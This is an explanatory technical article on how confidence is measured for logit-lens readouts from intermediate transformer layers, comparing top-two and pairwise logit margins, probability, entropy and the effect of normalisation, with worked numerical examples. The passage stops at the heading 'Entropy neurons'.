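# Confidence measures for intermediate readouts of transformer models

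## Reading a transformer's prediction before its final layer

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. To choose the next token, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and converts its internal state into a prediction only after the last one. Because that state has the same size at every layer, a researcher can run the conversion earlier. A prediction decoded from a layer before the last is called an intermediate readout. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, use these readouts to find the layer at which a model settles on an answer. Engineers use them to decide when a model can stop computing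 early. Both uses go wrong when the readout is unreliable, which is common.

### How a transformer turns its state into a prediction

Inside a transformer, every input token has its own vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*). Recording every vector after every layer produces a grid with one column per token and one row per layer.

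Two components in each layer do the adding. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Write $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$ at some position, $h_0$ for the vector that represents the input token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what attention and the MLP add in layer $k$. Then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field,

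$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at a middle layer is a partial sum of the final vector. A later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding the negative of that output.

After the last layer, $L$, the model applies a final normalisation. In many current models this step divides the vector by its overall scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a slightly longer version: *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) writes it out as subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, multiplying by the learned weights and adding a learned bias. The unembedding,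 a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the normalised vector into scores:

$$z = W_U \,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L).$$

The score $z_v$ of token $v$ is its logit. It is the dot product of that token's row with the normalised vector, so it is high when the two point in similar directions and both are long. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax converts them into probabilities:

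$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Exponentiating the logits makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values sum to one. Adding the same amount to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits.

### The logit lens

Nothing in these formulas requires the last layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives the reason in a line: the residual stream has the same dimension at every layer, so the output step fits any of its vectors. Replacing $h_L$ with $h_\ell$ gives

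$$z_\ell = W_U \,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(z_\ell).$$

This is the logit lens. Both the normalisation and the unembedding are the model's own, taken unchanged from the top of the stack, and the method needs no training. At the last layer it reproduces the model's real output. (Some accounts, including that of Barez and colleagues, leave the normalisation out of the formula to keep it short.)

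A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A network could rotate its vectors at each layer and still carry out exactly the same computation, but the unembedding would then turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 does not do this because its layers only add to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

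The best-known plots show GPT-2's predictions on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Each cell of the grid shows the top guess at one layer and position. The earliest layers sometimes give nonsense. Later layers give words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, which are often close to the final one long before the last layer. After "an aut", the lens first shows "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it shows "million", and the model finally predicts a comma where the abstract has "billion". Some answers become the top guess only in the last few layers, such as the second "plasma" in a test sentence that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice.

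The first logit lens plots also coloured each cell by the logit of its top guess, which tended to rise as the model converged on a good guess. The colour was already a rough sign of confidence, but it showed only the raw logit of one token, without comparing it to the logits of other tokens.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the logit lens's top token at every layer of Ministral-3-8B, an open model with 34 layers, for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The table shows three of these readouts at the final word, "of". The top tokens are real, but the logits are invented for illustration, as is the last column's assumption that 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of zero.

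| Layer | Top token | Logit of "Alles" | Logit of "city" | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alles | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.2% |
| 22 | city | 3.0 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 77% |
| 34 | Paris | 1.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 | 99.96% |

"Alles" is German for "everything" and has no visible connection to the sentence. "City" is on topic but only repeats the word before "of". "Paris" is the top token from layer 25 to the end, except at layer 32, where the top token is a run of underscores. A plot of only the top tokens would show "city" at layer 22 and omit that "Paris" is a close second with these logits.

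### Agreement and correctness

The readout at layer 22 fails two separate tests, agreement and correctness, though papers use the word "accuracy" for both. Agreement means that the readout's top token is the one the model finally outputs, and correctness means that it is the right answer according to some answer key. nostalgebraist's plots marked the two separately from the start, with an outline on each cell whose prediction matched the final prediction and an asterisk at each position where the model's prediction matched the word that actually came next.

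Later usage is less careful. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports a "logit lens accuracy" that approaches 100% in the last layers of two speech models. It counts a readout as correct if the final layer's top token is among the readout's top three. This measures loose agreement with the final layer, so it must reach 100% at the last layer however badly the model performs its task. Billa also plots logit lens accuracy by layer, but compares each top token with the known answer to prompts such as "2 + 5 =". On Billa's geography prompts, Gemma-2-2B gives the right answer 60.1% of the time, so an early readout that always matched the final layer's top token would be wrong on about 40% of them.

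When there is a single right answer and the model's final output is right, a readout that agrees with that output is correct and one that disagrees is incorrect. Agreement and correctness can differ only when the final output is wrong, because a readout that agrees with it is then incorrect and a correct readout must disagree.

In a minority of cases, an intermediate readout is right when the final output is wrong. On the arithmetic prompts that Gemma-2-2B gets wrong, Billa found that the lens ranked the right answer first in 17.2% of cases at its best layer. On number and weekday sequences, the share was zero. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, report a larger effect in Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The readouts from layer 23 on are right 41% of the time, compared with 32% for the final output. This is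 weak evidence, since the difference is only nine questions in a sample of 100, and the final output is more accurate in 14 of their 16 pairings of model and dataset. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a possible mechanism in letter counting, where components in the last layers lower the score of the right count.

When the answer key is the next word of a document, a readout scored as incorrect may be another reasonable continuation. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model also makes a prediction three tokens earlier, after "located in". Its final prediction there is "Paris", but the text continues with "the". Layer 32 reads "the", so it is scored as correct even though it disagrees with the output. The layers on either side read "Paris", which matches the output but is scored as incorrect, although "located in Paris" is grammatical and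 true.

### Full vocabulary or a few candidates

Measured accuracy also depends on which tokens the readout compares. A full-vocabulary readout takes the token with the highest logit in the entire vocabulary, while a restricted readout takes the highest among a few candidates, such as the letters A, B, C and D.

The set of tokens a readout can choose from determines how accurate a blind guess would be. Billa scores over Gemma-2-2B's whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, where a blind guess is almost never right, and finds an accuracy of zero from layer 0 through layer 15 on all five families of prompts. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal restrict the readout to four options, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Before the layer at which the ranking of the options abruptly settles, three of their four models score between 23% and 32%. The fourth, Mistral-7B, reaches 38%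 and 45% on two of the datasets, so some information about the answer is readable there earlier. Since 0% and 25% are both what guessing would give, the difference between the two papers' results is not evidence that early layers hold more information about multiple-choice questions than about sums. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), on why transformers miscount, takes the top token among the numbers 1 to 20, where a blind guess is right 5% of the time.

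Full-vocabulary scoring is strict and sometimes rejects a correct answer because of the form of its token. "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens, and *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats both as factually correct after "The capital of France is", although only the one with the space is grammatically right. An exact match against the answer key rejects the one without the space. Restricting the candidates avoids some of these near misses but introduces others. A middle layer may rank "b" or "second" above "B", as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, and a readout that ranks only the capital letters would miss this.

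Restriction can also hide that every candidate is unlikely, and this effect matters more for confidence. The candidates' probabilities are usually renormalised, meaning that each is divided by their total so that they sum to one. If only "city" and "Paris" are allowed at layer 10 in the table, the renormalised probability of "city" is 62%, which looks like a mild preference. Its probability over the full vocabulary, computed from the same logits, is 0.06%.

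Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, compute confidence both over the full vocabulary and over the answer letters alone. They ask three models whether a news article is real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. The two definitions give nearly the same results at the final layer. In the middle layers, the top token of the full vocabulary is often an ordinary word instead of A or B, and full-vocabulary accuracy stays near zero until about layer 22 of 32. A readout restricted to the two letters would still return one of them at those layers.

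### Why an early readout needs a confidence measure

The logit lens always gives a top token, even when the vector holds nothing that the unembedding can use, so an uninformative "Alles" looks just as definite as an informative "Paris". Training fits the unembedding only to the final vector. For that reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that early readouts can be poorly calibrated and limits its analysis to the last ten layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that most top tokens in early layers come from outside the thousand most frequent. Random draws from the vocabulary would give about the same result, since nearly all tokens lie outside that thousand. The lens also has systematic biases, which successors such as the tuned lens try to correct with a learned map for each layer.

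Ignoring the early layers helps, but depth is a crude guide to whether a readout is reliable. According to Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, the options' ranking typically settles at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 32 of 40 in IBM's Granite-3.3-2B. Readouts can still be unreliable after that layer. On QASC, a set of science questions, Llama's readouts from layer 18 on are right 59% of the time, against 74% for the final output. Some of those answers are already final and some will change, and the layer number doesn't show which. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, for example, a run of underscores displaces "Paris" two layers from the end.

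Lens plots usually attach a number to each top token. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), this is conventionally the token's probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. They add that the top token at layer 10 may still lose its place later. Researchers need to test whether a given number distinguishes the tokens that will last from those that will not, with separate tests for agreement and correctness.

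A confidence measure estimates only how likely the top token is to be the model's final output, or to be right. It cannot show that the model uses what the lens reads. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Zahedi and colleagues used a refined version of the lens and could clearly read "Texas" at the last position shortly before "Austin" appeared there. But when they edited the vectors across a set of similar questions to see what the answer depended on, they found that the model used the state or country at the position of the city's name, not at the last position.

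## What a logit margin is and how it differs from probability and entropy

A logit margin is one logit minus another. Logits are meaningful only relative to each other, so the difference between the top token's logit and those of other tokens is a natural candidate for a confidence measure. But papers use "margin" for several quantities, one of which is useful only if the correct answer is already known.

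### Three margins

Sort a readout's $V$ logits from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge z_{(V)}$. The top-two margin is the lead of the top token over the runner-up:

$$m = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}.$$

The logit margin is never negative, and it is zero when two tokens tie for first place. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) trace it to support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier, and to a 1989 handwriting-recognition system that used it to decide which inputs to reject. They revive it for classifiers that answer only when they are confident and leave the rest to a person.

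The pairwise margin compares two tokens that the researcher picks in advance:

$$m_{A,B} = z_A - z_B.$$

The sign of a logit margin shows which of the two tokens has the higher logit. For example, He and colleagues applied the logit lens to the small model Qwen3.5-2B with the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a" and found that the logit of "bug" was 20.37 higher than that of "insect". In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a given disease. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" at every layer.

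The truth margin compares the correct token, $y^*$, with its strongest rival:

$$t = z_{y^*} - \max_{y \ne y^*} z_y.$$

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) uses this definition to track models that answer questions about images. The table gives all three margins for the Eiffel Tower prompt, calculated from the same invented logits as before.

| Layer | Top token | Top-two margin | "Paris" minus "city" | Truth margin of "Paris" |
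|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alles | 1.1 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| 22 | city | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 34 | Paris | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When the top token is correct, the truth margin equals the top-two margin. When it is wrong, the truth margin is negative and its absolute value is at least the top-two margin, because the correct token ranks second at best.

A user with a new prompt can compute the top-two margin from the logits alone. The truth margin requires the correct answer, and a user who already has that doesn't need a confidence measure. A pairwise margin requires the correct answer only if the pair is defined by it. A user can compute the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" without knowing which is correct, but needs the correct answer to compute its logit minus that of a wrong answer, which circuit studies call the logit difference.

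Researchers don't always observe this distinction when they compare measures. Mann and colleagues list the truth margin, entropy and the probability of the model's answer as predictors of correctness for yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They score each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The truth margin reaches 0.72, 0.70 and 0.63 on three models, while entropy stays between 0.50 and 0.52. But the sign of the truth margin already shows whether a layer's top token is right, so the truth margin would score a perfect 1 by construction at the final layer of a model that outputs its top token. Its lead over entropy is therefore not evidence that a user could detect errors with a margin.

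Checking whether the top-two margin works as a confidence measure requires labelled answers, even though computing it does not. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *One Score, Two Decisions* with two scenarios in which the top score and the margin vary independently between 0 and 1. In the first, the leading candidate is right exactly when the margin exceeds 0.5, and in the second, exactly when the top score exceeds 0.5. Overall accuracy is 50% in both scenarios and the scores have the same distribution, so no statistic computed from the unlabelled scores can distinguish them. But a user who accepts only the half of cases with the largest margins is right every time in the first scenario and half the time in the second.

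### Shifts, ratios and scale

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves all margins unchanged, because $(z_A + c) - (z_B + c) = z_A - z_B$. Probabilities and entropy also stay the same, although each raw logit changes by $c$.

Jiang and colleagues treat a candidate's score as the sum of a level that all candidates share for a given input and a part specific to the candidate. Subtracting the runner-up's score removes the shared level, which can help or hurt. With Exomiser, a program that ranks genes by how well they fit a patient's symptoms, accepting the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the largest margins gave 29.0% accuracy, against 13.3% overall, while the top score was no use for selecting cases. But the shared level can also show whether any candidate fits. When they hid a random part of a collection of scientific abstracts, the margin was the worst of three signals of whether the collection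 still held a relevant one. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which studies models that match images to text prompts, splits the top logit in the same way. The top logit equals the average of the top two logits, which reflects how well the image matches the prompts at all, plus half the margin.

With a full-vocabulary readout, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's prediction, so the margin loses no relevant information by cancelling that constant. With a restricted readout, both the margin and renormalised probabilities can hide that every candidate is unlikely.

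A margin is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The softmax divides $e^{z_A}$ and $e^{z_B}$ by the same total, which cancels:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_B}} = e^{z_A - z_B}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{A,B} = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

The margin uses the natural logarithm, so a margin of 1 means that A is 2.7 times as probable as B, a margin of 2 means 7.4 times, and a margin of 10 means about 22,000 times. This scale makes changes in small probabilities easier to see. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments by language models, uses log ratios because the models gave "acceptable" less than a 10% chance in 59% of its examples. If "acceptable" rises from 0.1% to 1% and "unacceptable" has the remaining probability, the change is only 0.9 percentage points, but the margin rises by 2.3.

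Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $\lambda$ multiplies every margin by $\lambda$. The order of the tokens stays the same, and so does the ranking of inputs by margin, provided that $\lambda$ is the same for every input. The ranking by top probability can change. For example, suppose one input has logits (4, 2, 2, 2) and another has (4, 2.5, −3, −3). Their margins are 2 and 1.5, and their top probabilities are 0.71 and 0.82, so the first input ranks higher by margin but lower by top probability. After all the logits are tripled, the top probabilities are 0.993 and 0.989, and the first input ranks higher by both measures.

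Liang and colleagues explain the reversal by writing the top probability in terms of gaps:

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda (z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})}}.$$

When the logit scale $\lambda$ is small, the gaps between the top logit and all the others affect the top probability. As $\lambda$ grows, the terms for tokens with logits far below the top one vanish fastest, until only the runner-up's term matters and the top probability ranks inputs by confidence in the same order as the margin. Entropy provably gives the same ranking in this limit. However, the size of the margin depends on the scale, so a margin of 2 does not represent the same confidence in two models, or at two layers, whose logits have different spreads.

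### What a margin implies about the top probability

The top probability, $p_{(1)}$, is the softmax probability of the highest-scoring token. Separating the runner-up from the other rivals in the last formula, with $\lambda = 1$, gives

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + \sum_{j \ge 3} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})}}.$$

Each term in the sum is more than 0 and at most $e^{-m}$, since no other token can score above the runner-up. Setting all of them to $e^{-m}$ makes the probability as low as it can be, and setting them to 0 makes it as high as it can be:

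$$\frac{1}{1 + (V-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p_{(1)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

For a margin of 2 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the top probability can range from about 0.00015 to 0.88, so the margin alone barely constrains it. The top probability is at the lower end when the other 49,999 tokens tie for second place, and it approaches the upper end when only two tokens have any real chance.

The margin must be at least $\log(V-1)$ to guarantee a top probability of one half, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. This is 10.8 for 50,000 tokens and 12.5 for the 256,000 of Gemma-2-2B. Conversely, a top probability of 0.9 guarantees a margin of at least $\log 9$, or 2.2, for any vocabulary size.

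Between the two bounds, the result depends only on the total probability of all tokens below second place. If that total is $R$, the top two share $1 - R$ in the ratio $e^m$ to 1, and

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1 - R}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

In the Eiffel Tower example, the margins at layers 10 and 22 are similar (1.1 and 1.5), but the top probabilities are 0.2% and 77%. At layer 10, $R$ is 99.8%, so "Alles" leads "city", but the two tokens share only the remaining 0.2%. At layer 22, $R$ is only 6%. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives conditions under which the top probability is the best possible score for choosing which predictions to accept. Under those conditions, the margin is also optimal, but only if $R$ is much smaller than the runner-up's probability, which is far from true at layer 10.

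With only two candidates, $R$ is zero and all three measures give the same confidence ranking. The top probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and entropy falls steadily as the margin grows. *The Margin Knows the Background* notes this for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with two classes. The two-way entropy that Sakib and colleagues record at each layer therefore contains no information beyond the size of the Yes/No margin. The same is true of the confidence that Singh and colleagues compute over the letters A and B. At layer 10, "city" gets 62% when "Paris" is its only rival, which corresponds to a margin of 0.5.

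### Same margin, different distributions

Two more measures use the probabilities. The probability gap is the difference between the top two,

$$g = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} = p_{(1)}\,(1 - e^{-m}),$$

and entropy measures how widely the whole distribution is spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log V$ when all $V$ tokens are equally likely. For 50,000 tokens, that maximum is 10.8. Low entropy therefore indicates confidence, whereas high values of the other measures do. The names of these measures vary between papers. For example, *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) calls the probability gap the "softmax response" and uses it to decide when to stop computation early.

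For example, one readout over four tokens might have logits (4, 2, −3, −3) and another (4, 2, 2, 2). The exponentials of the logits sum to 62.1 for the first and 76.8 for the second, and dividing each exponential by its readout's sum gives the probabilities.

| | (4, 2, −3, −3) | (4, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.879, 0.119, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.711, 0.096, 0.096, 0.096 |
| Top-two margin | 2 | 2 |
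| Top probability | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probability gap | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The two extra candidates don't affect the margin because it uses only the top two logits. They do take a share of the total probability, which lowers the top probability and the gap between the top two probabilities. Entropy more than doubles, since it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

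Entropy uses the most information of the four measures, but some of that information may be irrelevant to whether the top token will keep its place. Consider two readouts in which the top token has a probability of one half. If a single rival has the other half, the logit margin is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If the other half is spread evenly over 49,999 tokens, the logit margin is 10.8 and the entropy is 6.1. The tie is therefore the more confident readout by entropy but the less confident one by logit margin, and the top probability is the same for both. The tie is also more fragile, in the sense that a specific rival is closer to overtaking the top token.

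The measures can also disagree when the numbers are less extreme, as with the distributions A = (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and B = (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). A is more confident by top probability (0.60 against 0.55) and by entropy, where lower means more confident (0.72 against 1.00). B is more confident by the gap between the top two probabilities (0.32 against 0.21) and by the logit margin (0.87 against 0.43).

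The gap is the difference between two tokens' probabilities, and the margin is the log of their ratio. At layer 10 of the Eiffel Tower example, the readout is nearly worthless, which is reflected in the gap of about 0.001 but not in the margin of 1.1. The margin is more informative near certainty. If two tokens hold all the probability, margins of 8 and 12 both give gaps above 0.999, so a plot of gaps would hardly distinguish them.

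A margin can also compare the top token with one ranked below the runner-up. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "logit gap" between the top token and a token of any chosen rank, and mostly uses the twentieth. The choice of rank made little difference in its tests on maths and science questions. Changing the comparison token from the third-ranked to the eleventh-ranked raised the chance that a correct response outscored an incorrect one to the same question from 61.4% to 62.5%. The tests did not include the runner-up, so they don't provide a direct comparison with the top-two margin.

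### The distance to the boundary between two tokens

Write $\tilde h = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$ for the normalised vector at a layer and $w_A$ for token A's row of the unembedding. Under the logit lens, each logit is a dot product, so

$$m_{A,B} = w_A \cdot \tilde h - w_B \cdot \tilde h = (w_A - w_B)\cdot \tilde h.$$

A pairwise margin thus measures how far the normalised vector extends along one fixed direction, the difference between two rows, so anything the rows share cancels. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences partly because they cancel the effect of components that raise both candidates' logits, and partly because they are nearly linear in the residual stream.

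They are only nearly linear because of the normalisation. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, work out its effect for the common version that divides a vector by its overall scale. If $d$ is the number of coordinates and each row absorbs the learned weights, then, leaving out any bias terms,

$$m_{A,B} = \sqrt{d}\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot \frac{h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}.$$

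Only the direction of the residual vector matters. Doubling its length leaves every margin as it was.

The two tokens tie wherever $(w_A - w_B)\cdot x = 0$, which is a flat boundary through the space of normalised vectors. Moving one unit straight towards it changes the margin by the length of $w_A - w_B$. The distance from $\tilde h$ to the boundary is therefore

$$\frac{|m_{A,B}|}{\lVert w_A - w_B \rVert}.$$

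A margin of 2 is a distance of 4 from the boundary if the difference between the rows has length 0.5, but a distance of 1 if it has length 2. The runner-up may not have the closest boundary. If its logit is 2 behind and the difference has length 2, its boundary is 1 unit away. A third token whose logit is 3 behind, with a difference of length 6, has a boundary only half a unit away.

An example from Liang and colleagues has four clusters of points in a plane, one in each quadrant, with centres one unit from the origin. Each class's row points at its cluster's centre, so the boundaries between classes are the two axes. The point (1.2, 0.1) is close to an axis and has a margin of 0.14, while the point (0.4, 0.4) has a margin of 0.57. Dividing these margins by $\sqrt 2$, the length of the difference between neighbouring classes' rows, gives 0.1 and 0.4, which are the points' distances to the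 nearest axis.

The top probabilities put the points in the opposite order, 0.45 for (1.2, 0.1) and 0.41 for (0.4, 0.4). Because the spread of the clusters is known, we can calculate the true probability that the predicted class is right, which is 72% at (1.2, 0.1) and 96% at (0.4, 0.4). The softmax probabilities are wrong because the logits are too small. Multiplying the logits by about 6.7 would make the probabilities exact, but a user with a real network has no formula for this correction. Liang and colleagues plot the fifth of the points that each score rejects. These points lie near the boundaries for the margin and near the origin for the top probability.

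They also propose a "geometric margin", which divides each logit by the length of its own row before subtracting. This margin differs from the distance above, and the division can change which class comes first.

Unlike the margin, the distance to the boundary depends partly on the choice of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes changes of coordinates that leave all output probabilities the same. For example, stretching every token's row tenfold along one axis and shrinking the normalised vectors tenfold along it preserves every dot product, and so every margin, but changes lengths and distances. Comparing distances therefore assumes that the model's own coordinates are the right ones.

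The dot-product formula also fails for some models. He et al. left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison because they apply a softcap, a function that compresses large logits, after the unembedding. A softcap preserves the order of tokens by logit but can change the order of inputs by margin. For example, if it replaces $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, the margin between top logits of 30 and 28 shrinks from 2 to 0.9, while the margin between 10 and 8.5 shrinks from 1.5 to 1.4. The log-ratio formula still works, but only with the capped logits.

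### Synonyms, spellings and answers of several tokens

All these measures treat tokens as competing alternatives, even when they mean the same thing. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* gives the example of a prediction split evenly between "cup" and "glass". The top-two margin is zero, although the kind of object may not be in doubt. Jiang and colleagues therefore restrict the margin to cases in which the top two candidates are distinct alternatives. Entropy has the same problem. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that it works purely on tokens, whereas other methods generate several answers and compare their meanings.

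Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When a model splits probability among several wordings of one meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", each wording gets less, and a wrong answer can win. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, that synonyms cannot change the winner if the probability outside the top two choices is smaller than the gap between them. Their example question is what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45.

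This test needs the probability gap because the logit margin doesn't show how much probability is left over. The margin here is 0.45, but it would also be 0.45 with probabilities of 0.055 and 0.035, where the leftover 0.91 could easily reverse the result. For models trained to follow instructions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the choices in the prompt and adding two worked examples limited the share of predictions that synonyms could have changed to at most 5%.

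For spelling variants, a researcher can group the tokens by answer and compare the groups. *Rule vs.Consequence* adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for the four opposite forms, and subtracts the logarithms of the two sums. In terms of logits, the margin between groups $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ is

$$\log \sum_{v \in \mathcal A} e^{z_v} - \log \sum_{v \in \mathcal B} e^{z_v}.$$

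If "Paris" has a logit of 8 with a leading space and 7.8 without one, and "London" has 5, the top-two margin is 0.2 but the grouped margin is 3.6. Grouping requires a list of variants, and a group with more entries has an advantage, since four forms with equal logits together score 1.4 higher than one form alone. Variants also affect the truth margin. In Mann and colleagues' formula, the strongest rival can be any other token, including another spelling of the right answer, so the truth margin can be negative even when the readout is right.

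Answers of several tokens are harder to score, because a readout at one position scores only the next token. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) asks models for their stance on a seven-point scale, where "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree" begin with the same token, so no measure at that position can separate them. Multiplying the probability of "Strongly" by the probability of "Agree" or "Disagree" at the next position gives each answer its own probability. The factor for "Strongly" is the same for both answers, so the log ratio of their probabilities is the pairwise margin between "Agree" and "Disagree" at that next position.

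This shortcut doesn't work when the answers differ from the first token. The probability of "whirlpool bath" is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token, and after the first token its context differs from that of "puddle". The softmax totals then differ and don't cancel, so the comparison requires log-probabilities, not logits. With an intermediate readout, the researcher also has to append the first token to the text to get a vector from which to decode the second. Mann and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the first content token of the right answer, and they list the resulting ambiguity among their limitations.

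Averaging a measure over all of an answer's tokens can give a higher score to an answer that the tokenizer splits into more pieces, even if that answer is no more likely to be right. Across five models, Zhou and colleagues found that the lead over the twentieth-ranked token averaged 15.1 logits on the first piece of a two-piece word and 21.4 on the second. This is probably because the first piece largely determines the word and the second only completes it. Leaving out the later pieces did not consistently make the average a better predictor of correctness.

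## How the decoding method changes the margin

Equal margins at two layers do not necessarily mean equal confidence, partly because of how the logit lens decodes the vectors. The final normalisation rescales each vector by its own length, and the unembedding is suited only to the last layer's coordinates. Other lenses change one or both of these steps, so the same vector can have a different margin, and even a different top token, under different lenses.

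### What the final normalisation cancels

Residual vectors usually get longer as layers add to them. Normalisation cancels this growth, because only a vector's direction affects its margins. Under the common version, a pairwise margin depends on the angle $\theta$ between the vector and the difference of the two tokens' rows:

$$m_{A,B} = \sqrt d\,\lVert w_A - w_B\rVert \cos\theta.$$

For vectors of 2,560 numbers and a row difference of length 0.5, the largest possible margin is 25.3, and a margin of 2 corresponds to an angle of 85.5°, close to a right angle. An early vector with no useful information comes out the same length as a final one, which is partly why the logit lens can give "Alles" a clear lead.

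The length of the residual stream vector also depends on components in directions that don't affect the margins, because they add nothing to any logit or add the same amount to all of them. When a layer writes in one of these directions, the vector gets longer but $(w_A - w_B)\cdot h$ stays the same, so normalisation shrinks every margin.

Suppose a vector has length 5 and a layer adds a perpendicular component of length 12 that the unembedding maps to zero. The new length is $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$, so after normalization every margin falls to 5/13 of its former value. The tokens keep their order, but a margin of 5.2 becomes 2.0, which lowers the odds of the first token over the second from about 181:1 to about 7:1. If a later layer subtracts the component, the margins return to their old size, although the vector has gained no information about the next token.

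The shrinkage differs between inputs, so it can also change which input has the larger margin. An input with a lead of 4 and no extra component now ranks above the one whose lead fell from 5.2 to 2.0.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, split any change in a margin into a direct part, from the change in the vector itself, and an indirect part, from the change in the vector's length. In the example, the direct part is zero. They deleted sentences from true/false questions and measured both parts at the last layer of several Qwen and Llama models. The indirect part was only 6% to 16% as large as the direct part, and it had the opposite sign in about half of the cases. Rescaling therefore contributes little to how a final margin responds to a change in the prompt. It could matter more between layers, where the outputs of whole layers accumulate.

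### Entropy neurons

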